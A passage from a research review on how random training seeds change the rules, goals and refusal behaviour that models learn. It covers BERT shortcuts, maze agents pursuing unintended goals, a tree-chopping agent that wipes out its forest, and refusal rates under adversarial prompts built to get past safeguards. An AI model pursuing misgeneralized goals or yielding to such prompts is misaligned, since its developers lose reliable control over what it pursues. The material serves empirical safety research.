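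### Do the models lie in separate valleys?

A wide spread might still consist of two groups. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for groups in the weights of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models. They took the five best and the five worst models on the misleading word-overlap pairs, then measured the loss barriers among these ten models on ordinary MNLI pairs by blending their weights, as Kwok and colleagues later did. They found little or no barrier between two good models or between two bad ones, but a clear barrier between a good model and a bad one.

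They then measured the distance between every pair of the 100 models using the *convexity gap*, the highest loss barrier on any stretch of the straight line between two models. A clustering algorithm that used only these distances put 12 models in a separate group. Those 12 averaged 9.6% on the misleading word-overlap pairs, compared with 30.1% for the others.

Another part of HANS provides better evidence that the groups follow different rules. It tests whether models assume that any complete clause in a sentence must be true, for example that "Unless the artist slept, the actor ran" implies that the artist slept. A model has to recognize clauses to make this mistake. Models that avoided it tended to be in the group of 12, which did worse on shared words. If that group were simply less capable, it should have done worse on both parts. Juneja and colleagues infer that its models treat a sentence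 as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger group detect structure but misuse it.

However, the groups differed slightly on the ordinary test, with average MNLI accuracies of 83.9% and 84.4%. That gap is large relative to the spread within each group. When the researchers fine-tuned 100 models to recognize duplicate questions, they again found two clusters, but these were only 1.2 points apart on the stress test and 0.7 points apart on the ordinary one, so there is little sign of two different rules in that task. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of 48 models was separate from the rest, and it did best on unfamiliar sentences.

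As training continued, duplicate-question models near the middle of a cluster moved further into it, while some shortcut models near the boundary moved towards the larger cluster. More training would not have fixed most of the shortcut models, but they might have been identifiable from a checkpoint partway through.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found where in the network this difference arises. They took the ten models that did best on the misleading word-overlap pairs and the ten that did worst, and joined the first layers of one model to the remaining layers of another. Joining a good model to a bad one barely reduced accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs if the join came early, but clearly reduced it if the join came in the last quarter of the network. Joining two good models or two bad ones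 did little harm at any layer. So the two groups process sentences in much the same way until the final layers. The experiment left out the 80 models in between, so it doesn't show whether the models divide sharply into two groups.

### Opposite rules from the same data

With natural text, nobody knows all the rules that fit the training data. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a task designed around two known rules. A network reads a string of parentheses and accepts or rejects it. Under the counting rule, it should accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one.

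| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | accept | accept | training |
| (()( | reject | reject | training |
|)( | accept | reject | stress test |

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report the full results. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, in 18 settings that differed in the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the strength of *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. In each setting, they trained one model for every combination of five initializations and three shuffles of the data. All models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings.

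On the stress test, 66 of the transformers accepted every string, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, though only three rejected them all. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, were far more consistent: every one rejected more than 60% of the strings, and none learned to count. The LSTMs also had more weights than the transformers, so architecture may not be the only reason they were more consistent.

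Much of the split among transformers came from the settings. Of the 66 pure counters, 61 had a single layer, and none of the 90 one-layer models learned nesting. The effect of chance therefore has to be measured among models with the same settings. Among those, changing only the initialization or only the shuffle often altered the rejection rate by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90. With a gap that large, one model almost always counted and the other almost always required nesting, although they had the same code, data, settings and ordinary score. Neither initialization nor shuffling had a clearly larger effect.

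This is the clearest case of chance determining which rule a model learns. But only 53% of the transformers settled on either rule by Li and colleagues' criterion, which requires the rejection rate to stay below 20% or above 80%.

Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 followed another rule, which the researchers had not planned for. They classified the test strings by their first symbol, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have used this rule on ordinary strings, because they would have accepted half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the finished network suppresses it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, even a complete list of the rules that fit the training data can omit the rule a model uses on other data.

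Among the deeper models, the rule could often be detected from how a model processed ordinary strings. Some had an attention head (a component that selects which symbols to draw on) that consistently distinguished the places where a parenthesis had closed too early. Of the models with such a head, 96% rejected most of the stress-test strings. However, 32% of the models that rejected most of those strings had no such head.

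### Do larger or better pretrained models vary less?

In the image experiments, BiT varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs but more on those with altered contrast and on ObjectNet. ResNet-50 varied less on the contrast photographs partly because it recognized only 9% of them, which left its accuracy little room to vary. Dividing each standard deviation by p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy, converts it approximately to log-odds and reduces this effect. On that scale, BiT varied less on three kinds of damage and about equally on brightness, but still about twice as much on ObjectNet. The BiT copies also shared one pretraining run, so their spread excludes any variation that different pretraining seeds would have added.

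*Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found that the accuracy of pretrained networks fine-tuned on ImageNet had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points across seeds, well below the spread on a smaller dataset without pretraining. Accuracy was measured on ordinary photographs, where Jordan's results suggest that most of the variation is noise.

Better pretraining seems to have helped with the word-overlap shortcut. Juneja and colleagues repeated their analysis with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer with slightly different settings. RoBERTa did much better on the misleading pairs, and its runs formed no clear clusters. But the clusters also largely disappeared in BERT when the researchers trained the new classification layer by itself before fine-tuning the whole network. So the split may have depended as much on how BERT was fine-tuned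 as on what it learned in pretraining.

Other comparisons show the opposite or are inconclusive. Jordan found far more real variance in BERT-large than in BERT-base on paraphrases. Li and colleagues' three-layer transformers were less predictable than their two-layer ones. The stereotype correlations covered a narrower range in BERT-large than in BERT-base, but BERT-large had only five pretraining seeds to BERT-base's 25, and smaller samples usually have narrower ranges.

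D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as models improve, underspecification may account for a larger share of the remaining errors. The RoBERTa results are consistent with this, because a model that no longer uses a shortcut can't vary in how much it uses it, but may still vary in other ways. A direct test would repeat the pretraining at several model sizes, with the rest of the recipe fixed, and measure behaviour that even the largest models still sometimes get wrong.

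### From a classifier's rule to an objective

An observer identifies a classifier's rule the same way as a learned objective, by running a stress test on which the candidates predict different behavior. The parentheses task and CoinRun share this structure.

The comparison is weaker on competence, because it is hard to tell whether a classifier lacks the goal or the ability. The CoinRun agent's skill showed that it had the ability but not the goal. One-layer transformers, however, may count parentheses because they can't learn nesting, and BERT may fail on passives because it can't work out who did what. By Shah and colleagues' standard, a researcher would have to show that a little tuning lets the model follow the intended rule before treating its failure as anything like a wrong goal.

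A classifier also gives one answer at a time, and its answer doesn't affect what it sees next. The main evidence that an agent is pursuing something is that it overcomes obstacles or reaches the same result by another route, and a classifier has no chance to do either. In terms of the "agents and devices" test, a classifier's rule is closer to a device.

We also can't assume that agents vary between runs as much as classifiers do. The feedback between an agent's behaviour and its training data could make agents diverge more, yet the CoinRun agents mostly agreed on a goal, just as the LSTMs mostly agreed on nesting. The classifier experiments show that the seed can affect which rule a model learns when the rules have equal held-out scores, but we need experiments on agents to measure how often it affects which goal they learn.

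## How much the goals of reinforcement-learning agents differ between runs

The most direct evidence on agents comes from the maze study by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They could do this because they had simplified the game. In the original experiment, the mazes ranged from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and one training run took about 40 hours on a GPU. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed the size at 5×5, redrew the objects in pure colours and removed dead ends so that neither object could block the only path to the other. A run then took about 40 minutes.

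The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, for 10 million steps each. The agents differed only in their seed, which set both the initial weights and the training mazes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers then tested each agent in the same 1,000 unfamiliar mazes, which contained two other objects, and recorded which one it reached first. As before, they measured competence by average episode length and counted choosing an object in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

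Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. Most agents stayed competent in both tests. With 1,000 mazes per agent, the standard error of each preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so measurement noise can't explain why some agents strongly preferred the line and others strongly preferred the gem.

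From the first test alone, the seed would have seemed hardly to matter. The spread between runs therefore depends on both the training recipe and the test, and runs that differ little on one test may differ more on another.

### Which colour channel an agent relies on

Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that each agent had learned to rely, more or less arbitrarily, on either the red or the green channel, the two colour grids in which a yellow line is visible. The nine background textures in the mazes made this harder to test because their colours are unevenly spread over the channels. So they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, where a pure red line is invisible in the green channel and a green line is invisible in the red one.

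| The agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red channel | Sees both | Sees only the gem | Sees only the red line |
| Green channel | Sees only the gem | Sees both | Sees only the green line |

On black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines against the gem were much more similar, which supports the idea that the textures caused the earlier difference. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect of agents that use both channels. The agents that preferred the red line lost some competence, unlike those that preferred the green line. The researchers guess that this is due to the colours of the walls or of the mouse (the agent's figure in the game).

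The table also suggests how individual agents should behave. An agent that picks the green line over the red line probably relies on the green channel, so it should also pick the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a regression across the 100 agents, and the first preference explained 56% of the variance in the second (R² = 0.56). They had expected a closer fit. Noise from 1,000 mazes per test is too small to account for much of the other 44%. Some of it may come from fitting a straight line to preferences that level off near 20% and 80%, but some agents clearly don't fit the green-channel explanation. Agent-8894 (agents are named after their seeds) preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. If it used only the green channel, it would have gone to the gem. The researchers suggest that it had learned the shape of a line and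 preferred that shape more strongly than it preferred green.

Shape probably also mattered to the other agents that strongly preferred the green line. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that relied on this channel and ignored shape would have no reason to prefer either.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no ambiguity about colour, because the line appears in only one colour channel. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they again split about evenly, which the researchers don't explain. The agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, choosing a red line over them more than 80% of the time. The researchers think the agents may have mistaken the other lines for walls. Yellow contains green, so perhaps some agents avoided the yellow line for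 the same reason, but nobody has tested this.

Whether the seed changed the agents' *goals* depends on how "goal" is defined. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so it will go to the gem whatever it values. The original maze had the same fault when shrinking the picture erased the line. Such choices are weak evidence of whether an agent values colour more than shape. On the behavioural definition, though, "go to whatever is bright in the green channel" and "go to whatever is bright in the red channel" are two learned objectives. Both fit the training mazes perfectly, but they lead competent agents to different objects. In this sense, the study shows that a seed can decide what an agent pursues.

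### One agent in 512

After noticing outliers in these results, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three channels, which gives an agent more ways to learn the task. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, and searched the results with clustering and outlier-detection tools as well as by simple sorting. These are some of the agents they picked out:

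| Agent | Unusual preference | Unusual loss of competence |
|---|---|---|
| 439 | Strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line | None: highly capable in that test |
| 410 | Very strongly preferred blue lines | None when choosing between red and green |
| 1278 | Very strongly preferred blue lines | Failed when choosing between red and green |
| 2505 | Had no preference between colours | None in any test |
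| 2875 | Favoured purple lines | Worse than random when each line was pure red, green or blue |
| 9510 | None noted | Lost much of its competence when the maze held two white lines |

Agent-439 is the clearest case of an unusual goal, because no other highly capable agent in the sweep strongly preferred the white gem to the yellow line. Agent-9510 had trouble when offered two copies of the thing it had learned to seek, and Agent-2875 had trouble with pure colours. Both are failures of competence and should not be counted as misgeneralized goals. Agent-1278 shows why researchers should look at both columns. Its failure with red and green lines would make sense if it relied on the blue channel, where those lines are invisible.

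Moderately good performance can be just as misleading, because an agent can achieve it without choosing between the objects. In a test of agents trained on yellow lines, both objects were invisible, yet some agents still reached one in about 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random agent. These faster agents presumably had an efficient way of searching the maze.

One in 512 is only a rough estimate of how often agents like Agent-439 occur, and unusual agents in general were more common in this sweep. Ramanauskas and Şimşek list ten, but dismiss one, whose preferences among three colours were circular by tiny margins, as almost certainly a statistical artefact. The other nine make up nearly 2% of the sweep. That figure depends on what the researchers considered odd and how many tests they ran. With more kinds of test, they would probably have found more one-of-a-kind agents.

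### When nearly every run learns the same goal

These splits contrast with earlier demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues report that the unintended behaviour was consistent across multiple seeds in all their games, including CoinRun and Keys and Chests. In another of the games, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner did not stop this. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location had become an imperfect predictor of the reward.

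But the yellow-line maze also gave consistent results at first. In the original version, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 trials, and the preference recurred with other seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found the disagreement in their simplified version only when they changed the colour of the line. The CoinRun agents might also disagree on a test that nobody has tried, such as one that separates two versions of "keep moving right".

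There is good reason to expect more agreement between runs in CoinRun, because "move right" is much easier to learn than the alternative. The red and green channels are nearly interchangeable, so a small accident early in training can determine which one the agent learns to use. If this is right, runs should split when two goals are about equally easy to learn and agree when one is much easier.

An experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues bears on the second half of that prediction. In one of their mazes, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, which lies on a dish in most training levels. The cheese always occupies one channel of the agent's input, and the researchers varied how many channels repeated the position of the dish. With one channel for each, the two goals are symmetric, and standard training fairly reliably taught agents to pursue the cheese even when few levels separated it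 from the dish. Extra channels for the dish made it easier to perceive without changing the reward, and agents became much more likely to pursue it instead of the cheese.

The symmetric version would suit a seed sweep well. If the dish and the cheese were always in the same place during training, nothing would favour either as the goal, and which one each run learns to pursue should depend on chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report averages over seeds, which can't show whether the runs split this way.

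### Goals that differ by degree

An agent can pursue more than one thing at once. In Monster Gridworld, a game by Shah and colleagues, an agent on a 14×14 grid earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster runs into a shielded agent, the monster and one shield disappear. Shields earn no points, so the best policy is to collect them while monsters remain and then concentrate on apples.

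The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200, then tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that wants shields only for protection and one that always prefers shields to apples are hard to tell apart in the short episodes. A range of goals between these two would also do well in training. In the longer test, the agents trained on short episodes often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Shah and colleagues place the goal these agents learned in the middle of the range. Agents trained on 100 steps had met situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

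The difference here came from the length of the training episodes, which is part of the recipe, so it is not evidence that seeds produce goals of varying strength. The researchers trained ten agents for each length, but they discarded the best and worst performers and reported the mean of the other eight, which hides most of the information a study of seeds would need. A mean in the middle of the spectrum could come from eight agents that each moderately prefer shields, or from some that always prefer shields and some that have learned the intended goal. Distinguishing these cases would require plotting each agent's shields and apples separately, including the two discarded agents.

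In Tree Gridworld, from the same paper, the runs did agree. An agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. Early in training, the agent is so clumsy that chopping faster always earns more reward. Once it becomes skilled, it usually destroys the whole forest, and it learns to leave some trees standing only after a long period of almost no reward. The published graphs show one randomly chosen run, but Shah and colleagues saw the same behavior with other seeds. The agent's growing skill created the unfamiliar situation, so every run went through the same bad phase.

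A single network can also pursue different goals in different places. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes. The mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and to the cheese's old location in others. The researchers took 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the two, and tried to predict its choice from three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese from the square where the routes divided. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. How often the mouse chooses the cheese therefore depends on which mazes it is given. Two runs tested on different mazes could appear to have different goals even if they would behave identically in the same mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided this problem by giving every agent the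 same 1,000 mazes.

### Same goal, different conventions

The seed can also determine which of several equally good conventions cooperating agents learn. Suppose two agents must pass each other in a corridor. Keeping left works as well as keeping right if both agents do the same, so one pair may learn to keep left and another to keep right. Researchers detect this with *cross-play*, in which they pair agents from different training runs and compare their score with that of agents trained together. A large drop means the runs learned incompatible conventions.

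Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that standard methods of training cooperative agents typically lead to arbitrary conventions that fail with unfamiliar partners. They studied Other-Play, a method designed to prevent this, in a cooperative game called Yokai. They wrote 22 versions of the training code, which differed in details such as the network's architecture and how its weights were initialized, and trained eight seeds of each, producing 176 policies. Half the versions produced agents that played poorly even with their own partners, so the researchers excluded them. Among the rest, pairs of agents from different seeds of the same version scored 4.89 on average, and pairs from different versions scored 4.85. Changing the code therefore caused no detectable incompatibility beyond that caused by changing the seed. If the same were true of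 goals, a seed sweep would also give some indication of how much goals would differ when another team reimplements a recipe, but this result comes from one game and one method.

Wolski and colleagues also found that cross-play scores tended to fall into several clusters, so a study needs enough seeds to sample every cluster. In one version, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest, and a study with fewer seeds could easily have misjudged that version.

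Other tasks leave less room for arbitrary conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), researchers trained five driving agents with different seeds and had them share the road. The agents drove about as successfully with one another as with copies of themselves. These results are not direct evidence about goals, since cooperating agents can have the same goal and still get in each other's way. But they are consistent with the idea that the seed matters most when several solutions are about equally good and equally easy to find.

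### From small mazes to larger systems

More recent studies of agents' goals have not measured how those goals vary by seed. Brown and Young trained 298 agents but only one per pipeline. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used eight seeds in one of their mazes and published the mean and its standard error. Readers can calculate the standard deviation between runs from these figures, but can't tell whether the runs formed two groups. The 2023 maze study therefore remains the best source on how a population of agents divides by goal.

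The proportions measured in this maze experiment can't be carried over to larger systems. Even in a 5×5 maze, the share of agents that preferred the line changed with the colours of the line and the background. The task also contained an almost perfect tie, because the researchers made yellow from equal parts red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that such pure colours are rare in real images, and that their simplified maze may be too uniform for agents to generalize meaningfully. They expect more complex agents that learn from images to develop a real preference between colour and shape.

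The goals of larger systems could vary more or less between runs than those of the maze agents. They might vary less because richer training includes more situations in which different goals lead to different behaviour, and because several fine-tuning runs usually share one pretrained network, which tends to make their outcomes more alike. They might vary more because a richer world has many more features that coincide with reward, some of which may be nearly as interchangeable as two colour channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that outliers like Agent-439 could exist among large models, but regard a sweep of frontier models as infeasible. Their more modest conclusion is that an explanation of why one trained model behaves as it does may no longer hold if its developers retrain it with another seed.

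A small recent experiment outside the maze shows how easily this could happen. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of whether policies reason faithfully, compares two rewards for reinforcement learning, with three seeds each. The dependence gap, the quantity it measures, was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the reward based on accuracy, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 for the one based on faithfulness. Each of the six results was individually statistically significant. The averages differ by about 0.06, but the runs with the accuracy reward have a standard deviation of about 0.09 and differ in sign. Three seeds per reward are far too few to estimate that spread well, and the gap doesn't measure goals. But a researcher who had trained one model with the accuracy reward could have reported a significant effect in either direction, depending on the seed.

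## How much refusals differ between language models trained alike

Most seed sweeps on language models vary only post-training, the short stage that shapes behaviour, because repeating it takes little compute. Pretraining on general text takes far more, so researchers have repeated it mainly with small models. These pretraining experiments matter for learned objectives because post-training always starts from one particular pretrained model.

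### Ordinary behaviour across pretraining seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the pretraining seed by comparing ten runs of Pythia, an open family of language models, at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The seed determined the initial weights and the contents of each batch. Nearly all runs of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and improved at about the same points in training.

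Their individual answers agreed much less. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. Between seeds, κ settled at about 0.5. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, c is 0.25, so two models with κ = 0.5 agree on 62.5% of questions. Agreement had been higher early in training, at about 0.7, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were then all choosing the same wrong answers.

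Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, had sudden spikes in training loss and finished with clearly lower scores, which reflected lower competence. Their weight statistics had become unusual long before the scores fell.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten seeds through training. They compared the probabilities P and Q that two models give to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) using the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

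Σ P ln(P/Q),

which is 0 if the two models make identical predictions. If one model gives two words a 50% chance each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | Nearly constant | Treating all tokens as about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Learning how common each token is |
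| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Starting to use context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest | Refining their use of context |

The models kept getting better at predicting text even while they grew less alike. The larger ones later converged again, but the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. This offers some hope that scale will make runs agree, although even the larger models had at most 410 million parameters. Runs with different seeds converged on common tokens and on function words such as "the", but they ended further apart on rare tokens than they had started.

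### Refusals after identical post-training

None of those models had learned to refuse requests. Chang and colleagues added refusal training to models from DataDecide, a public collection of pretraining runs. They took three runs on each of 25 pretraining datasets, which gave 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each. They then post-trained each one twice on the same data, which included about 110,000 safety examples, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples.

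Each of the resulting 150 models responded to 3,212 adversarial prompts, meaning harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers correlated the models' refusal rates prompt by prompt, using Spearman's correction to remove sampling noise.

| What two models share | Mean correlation of their refusal rates |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run (only the post-training seed differs) | 0.984 |
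| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The order was the same for all 25 datasets. Every pair of models from a shared run agreed more closely than any pair from different runs on the same data. On average, changing the run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032.

The effect of data was small partly because of which datasets were in the collection. One dataset kept only the top 3% of documents ranked by a filter for educational text, and models trained on it correlated at just 0.647 with models trained on other data. For that dataset, changing the data mattered almost as much as changing the run. More varied datasets would probably have shown a larger average effect.

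An automated judge decided which answers counted as refusals. Models from the same pretraining run write very similar answers, so the judge could have repeated its mistakes across them and inflated their agreement. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. By their labels, the correlation between models was 0.156 higher when they shared a pretraining run (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 higher by the judge's labels, so the judge's mistakes may have widened the gap but did not create it. The judge also missed many refusals. It labelled 47% of answers to the adversarial prompts as refusals, and correcting for its errors raises this to about 72%.

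### Which prompts, and how often

These correlations don't reflect how often a model refuses overall. Pretraining data had more influence on that rate than on which prompts a model refused. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in overall rates to the dataset (95% interval 12–70%), 32% to the pretraining run (16–59%) and 19% to the post-training seed (11–37%). The intervals are wide, so the ranking of the three is uncertain, and it also changes with the judge and the type of prompt. The table uses the judges' uncorrected labels, so its first row differs slightly from the figures above.

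| Prompts and judge | Shared run | New run, same data | New data | Variance in overall rate: data / run / post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, main judge | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 | 51 / 31 / 18% |
| Adversarial, second judge | 0.987 | 0.842 | 0.815 | 23 / 49 / 28% |
| Plainly worded harmful requests | 0.990 | 0.890 | 0.861 | 62 / 29 / 9% |
| Harmless requests | 0.987 | 0.867 | 0.844 | 12 / 72 / 16% |

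The three columns of correlations hardly depend on these choices, but the split in the last column does. The pretraining run mattered most for how often models refused harmless requests.

Overall refusal rates typically differ by only a few percentage points. On the adversarial prompts, the standard deviation was 3.5 points between datasets, 2.7 between runs on the same data and 2.1 between post-training seeds. Estimating a dataset's average from a single model therefore gives a standard error of √(2.7² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.4 points, about as large as the standard deviation between datasets. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, 23% of the comparisons put the datasets in the opposite order from the averages of all six models per dataset.

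Fine-tuning seeds can also shift the overall refusal rate. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each of two datasets. Their harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

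Some of that range is noise, since the models sampled their answers at random. With 440 requests and a score near 0.77, the standard error is at most 2 points, so the scores of five identical models could typically span up to 5 points. The 9-point range is also the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length. The seed probably contributed to it, but 9 points is a poor estimate of the seed's usual effect. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so a researcher who used only one seed would still have found that it increased harm.

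Large differences between developers' models probably come from deliberate choices. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varied less within model families than between them, even across several generations. It suggests that each family's post-training objectives affect refusals more than model size does.

### Repeating a run from its own seed

If the pretraining seed caused these differences, reusing it should remove them. Chang and colleagues tested this by repeating one DataDecide run twice. They checked that the initial weights matched the original exactly and that the data came in the same order. Only the hardware, the software versions and the rounding errors of parallel computation could differ. They also trained two hybrids, each with the initial weights of one released run and the data order of another.

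| What the two pretraining runs share, besides their data | Mean correlation after post-training |
|---|---|
| Everything (they are one run) | 0.985 |
| Initial weights and data order | 0.844 |
| Initial weights only | 0.822 |
| Data order only | 0.822 |
| Neither, in the comparison with hybrids | 0.823 |
| Neither, among the three released runs | 0.814 |

Repeating the seed closed only about 18% of the gap in agreement between different runs and a shared run. Even this small gain is doubtful, because the first rerun also agreed unusually well with runs that had other seeds (0.828 on average), and on harmless requests the same-seed runs agreed less than the released runs did (0.819 against 0.851).

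In a separate test, the weights of runs with the same seed differed after one training step. By the end of the full reruns, their weights were about 94% as far apart as those of runs with different seeds. This fits the earlier finding that tiny changes near the start of training can grow until two networks diverge. The image generators of Dufour and colleagues, by contrast, varied much less when every seed was fixed.

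The seed therefore gives a developer very little control over refusals in this setting. Other people can reproduce a model's refusals if the developer publishes the weights, but the code, data and seed are not enough unless the computation is deterministic to the last bit. In a study of run-to-run variance, repeating a seed gives almost as much variety as using a new one.

The hybrids can't show that initial weights and data order have no effect of their own. Rounding alone was enough to make the runs diverge, which would hide most of any effect of either factor. There was also only one hybrid of each kind, and the intervals cover variation between prompts but not between runs.

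Post-training was far more repeatable than pretraining. The team post-trained 12 models a second time with the same seeds but divided the work differently among the processors. The refusal rates of the originals and their copies correlated at 0.9999. Rounding errors, which had a large effect over 100 billion tokens of pretraining, had no detectable effect in post-training.

### Is 0.811 high or low?

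A correlation of 0.811 means that one run's refusal rates predict about 66% of the variance between prompts in another run's rates (0.811² ≈ 0.66). For two runs on the same data, one model answered at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10% of the time on only about seven of the 3,211 prompts in this comparison. On the tenth of prompts that one model answered most often, a model from a different run answered 93% as often, so one model's failures to refuse are a good guide to another's.

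Some prompts are harder to refuse than others, which makes any two models' refusal rates look alike. Suppose each model's refusal rate on a prompt is the sum of a part common to all models, set by the prompt's difficulty, and a part specific to that model. If the common part has four times the variance of the specific part, two models' refusal rates will correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 even if their specific parts are unrelated.

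The correlation between models that share neither run nor data, 0.779, gives a rough estimate of this common part, which leaves 0.221 of the variance. Sharing the data adds 0.032 to the correlation, sharing the run adds another 0.173, and the remaining 0.016 depends on the post-training seed. If these parts simply add up, the pretraining run accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variance that isn't common to all the models.

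Chang and colleagues also removed the effect of difficulty more directly. They took 1,212 of the prompts from a published benchmark, where each prompt combines two kinds of component that recur in many prompts. For each model, they estimated how much each component affected refusals and subtracted these effects, leaving only what was specific to each combination.

| What two models share | Correlation after removing the components' effects |
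|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.946 |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.421 |
| Neither | 0.365 |

The gap between a shared run and a new one grew from 0.210 on these prompts to 0.525. This calculation removes more than common difficulty, because a component's effect can differ between runs. It therefore shows how much models disagree about specific combinations, and their overall agreement should still be measured by 0.811, not 0.421.

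The differences are also systematic. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and tried to match it with the other model from the same run, using only their refusal rates. They succeeded every time, and 98% of the time when they used random sets of only 50 prompts. Chance differences between answers would not let them match models so reliably.

One model's behavior predicts reasonably well which prompts are hard in general, but much less reliably how a model from another run will handle a particular prompt. Of the prompts that one model answered at least 90% of the time, a second model from the same run also answered 75% at least that often. For a model from another run on the same data, the figure was 61%.

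### Other safety data and larger models

All of these comparisons keep the post-training recipe fixed. Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety examples with the same number from other public collections. Models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data correlated at 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs with the same safety data. The team had predicted the opposite. Nearly all of the drop came from one of the two sources of adversarial prompts, which had also supplied some of the original safety examples. Changing the run had almost the same effect with either set of safety data (0.178 and 0.175).

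Pretraining can also affect how well refusals survive later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes branches of one pretraining run that received different text in a short final stretch. In Chang and colleagues' summary, the branches refused alike after supervised fine-tuning but differently after a further, identical stage of post-training. The difference in text was deliberate, not a result of the seed, but testing refusals only after supervised fine-tuning would have missed its effect.

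The largest models in Chang and colleagues' study have 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people use. The gap between a shared run and a new run showed no clear trend with model size. It was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. When the judge instead labelled whether answers were harmful, the gap rose with size, from 0.064 to 0.114 to 0.165. The smallest models refused so rarely that there was less variation to measure.

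Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that larger models might agree more, but their models diverged most on rare tokens, so this may not hold for adversarial prompts, which are unusual text. The main obstacle to finding out is the compute required. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two fine-tuning seeds on a larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed between seeds by at most 2.3 percentage points, and the rate of refusals of harmless requests by at most 8 points. Two seeds give only a rough idea of the spread, and both started from the same pretrained model.

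### Does a refusal reveal a goal?

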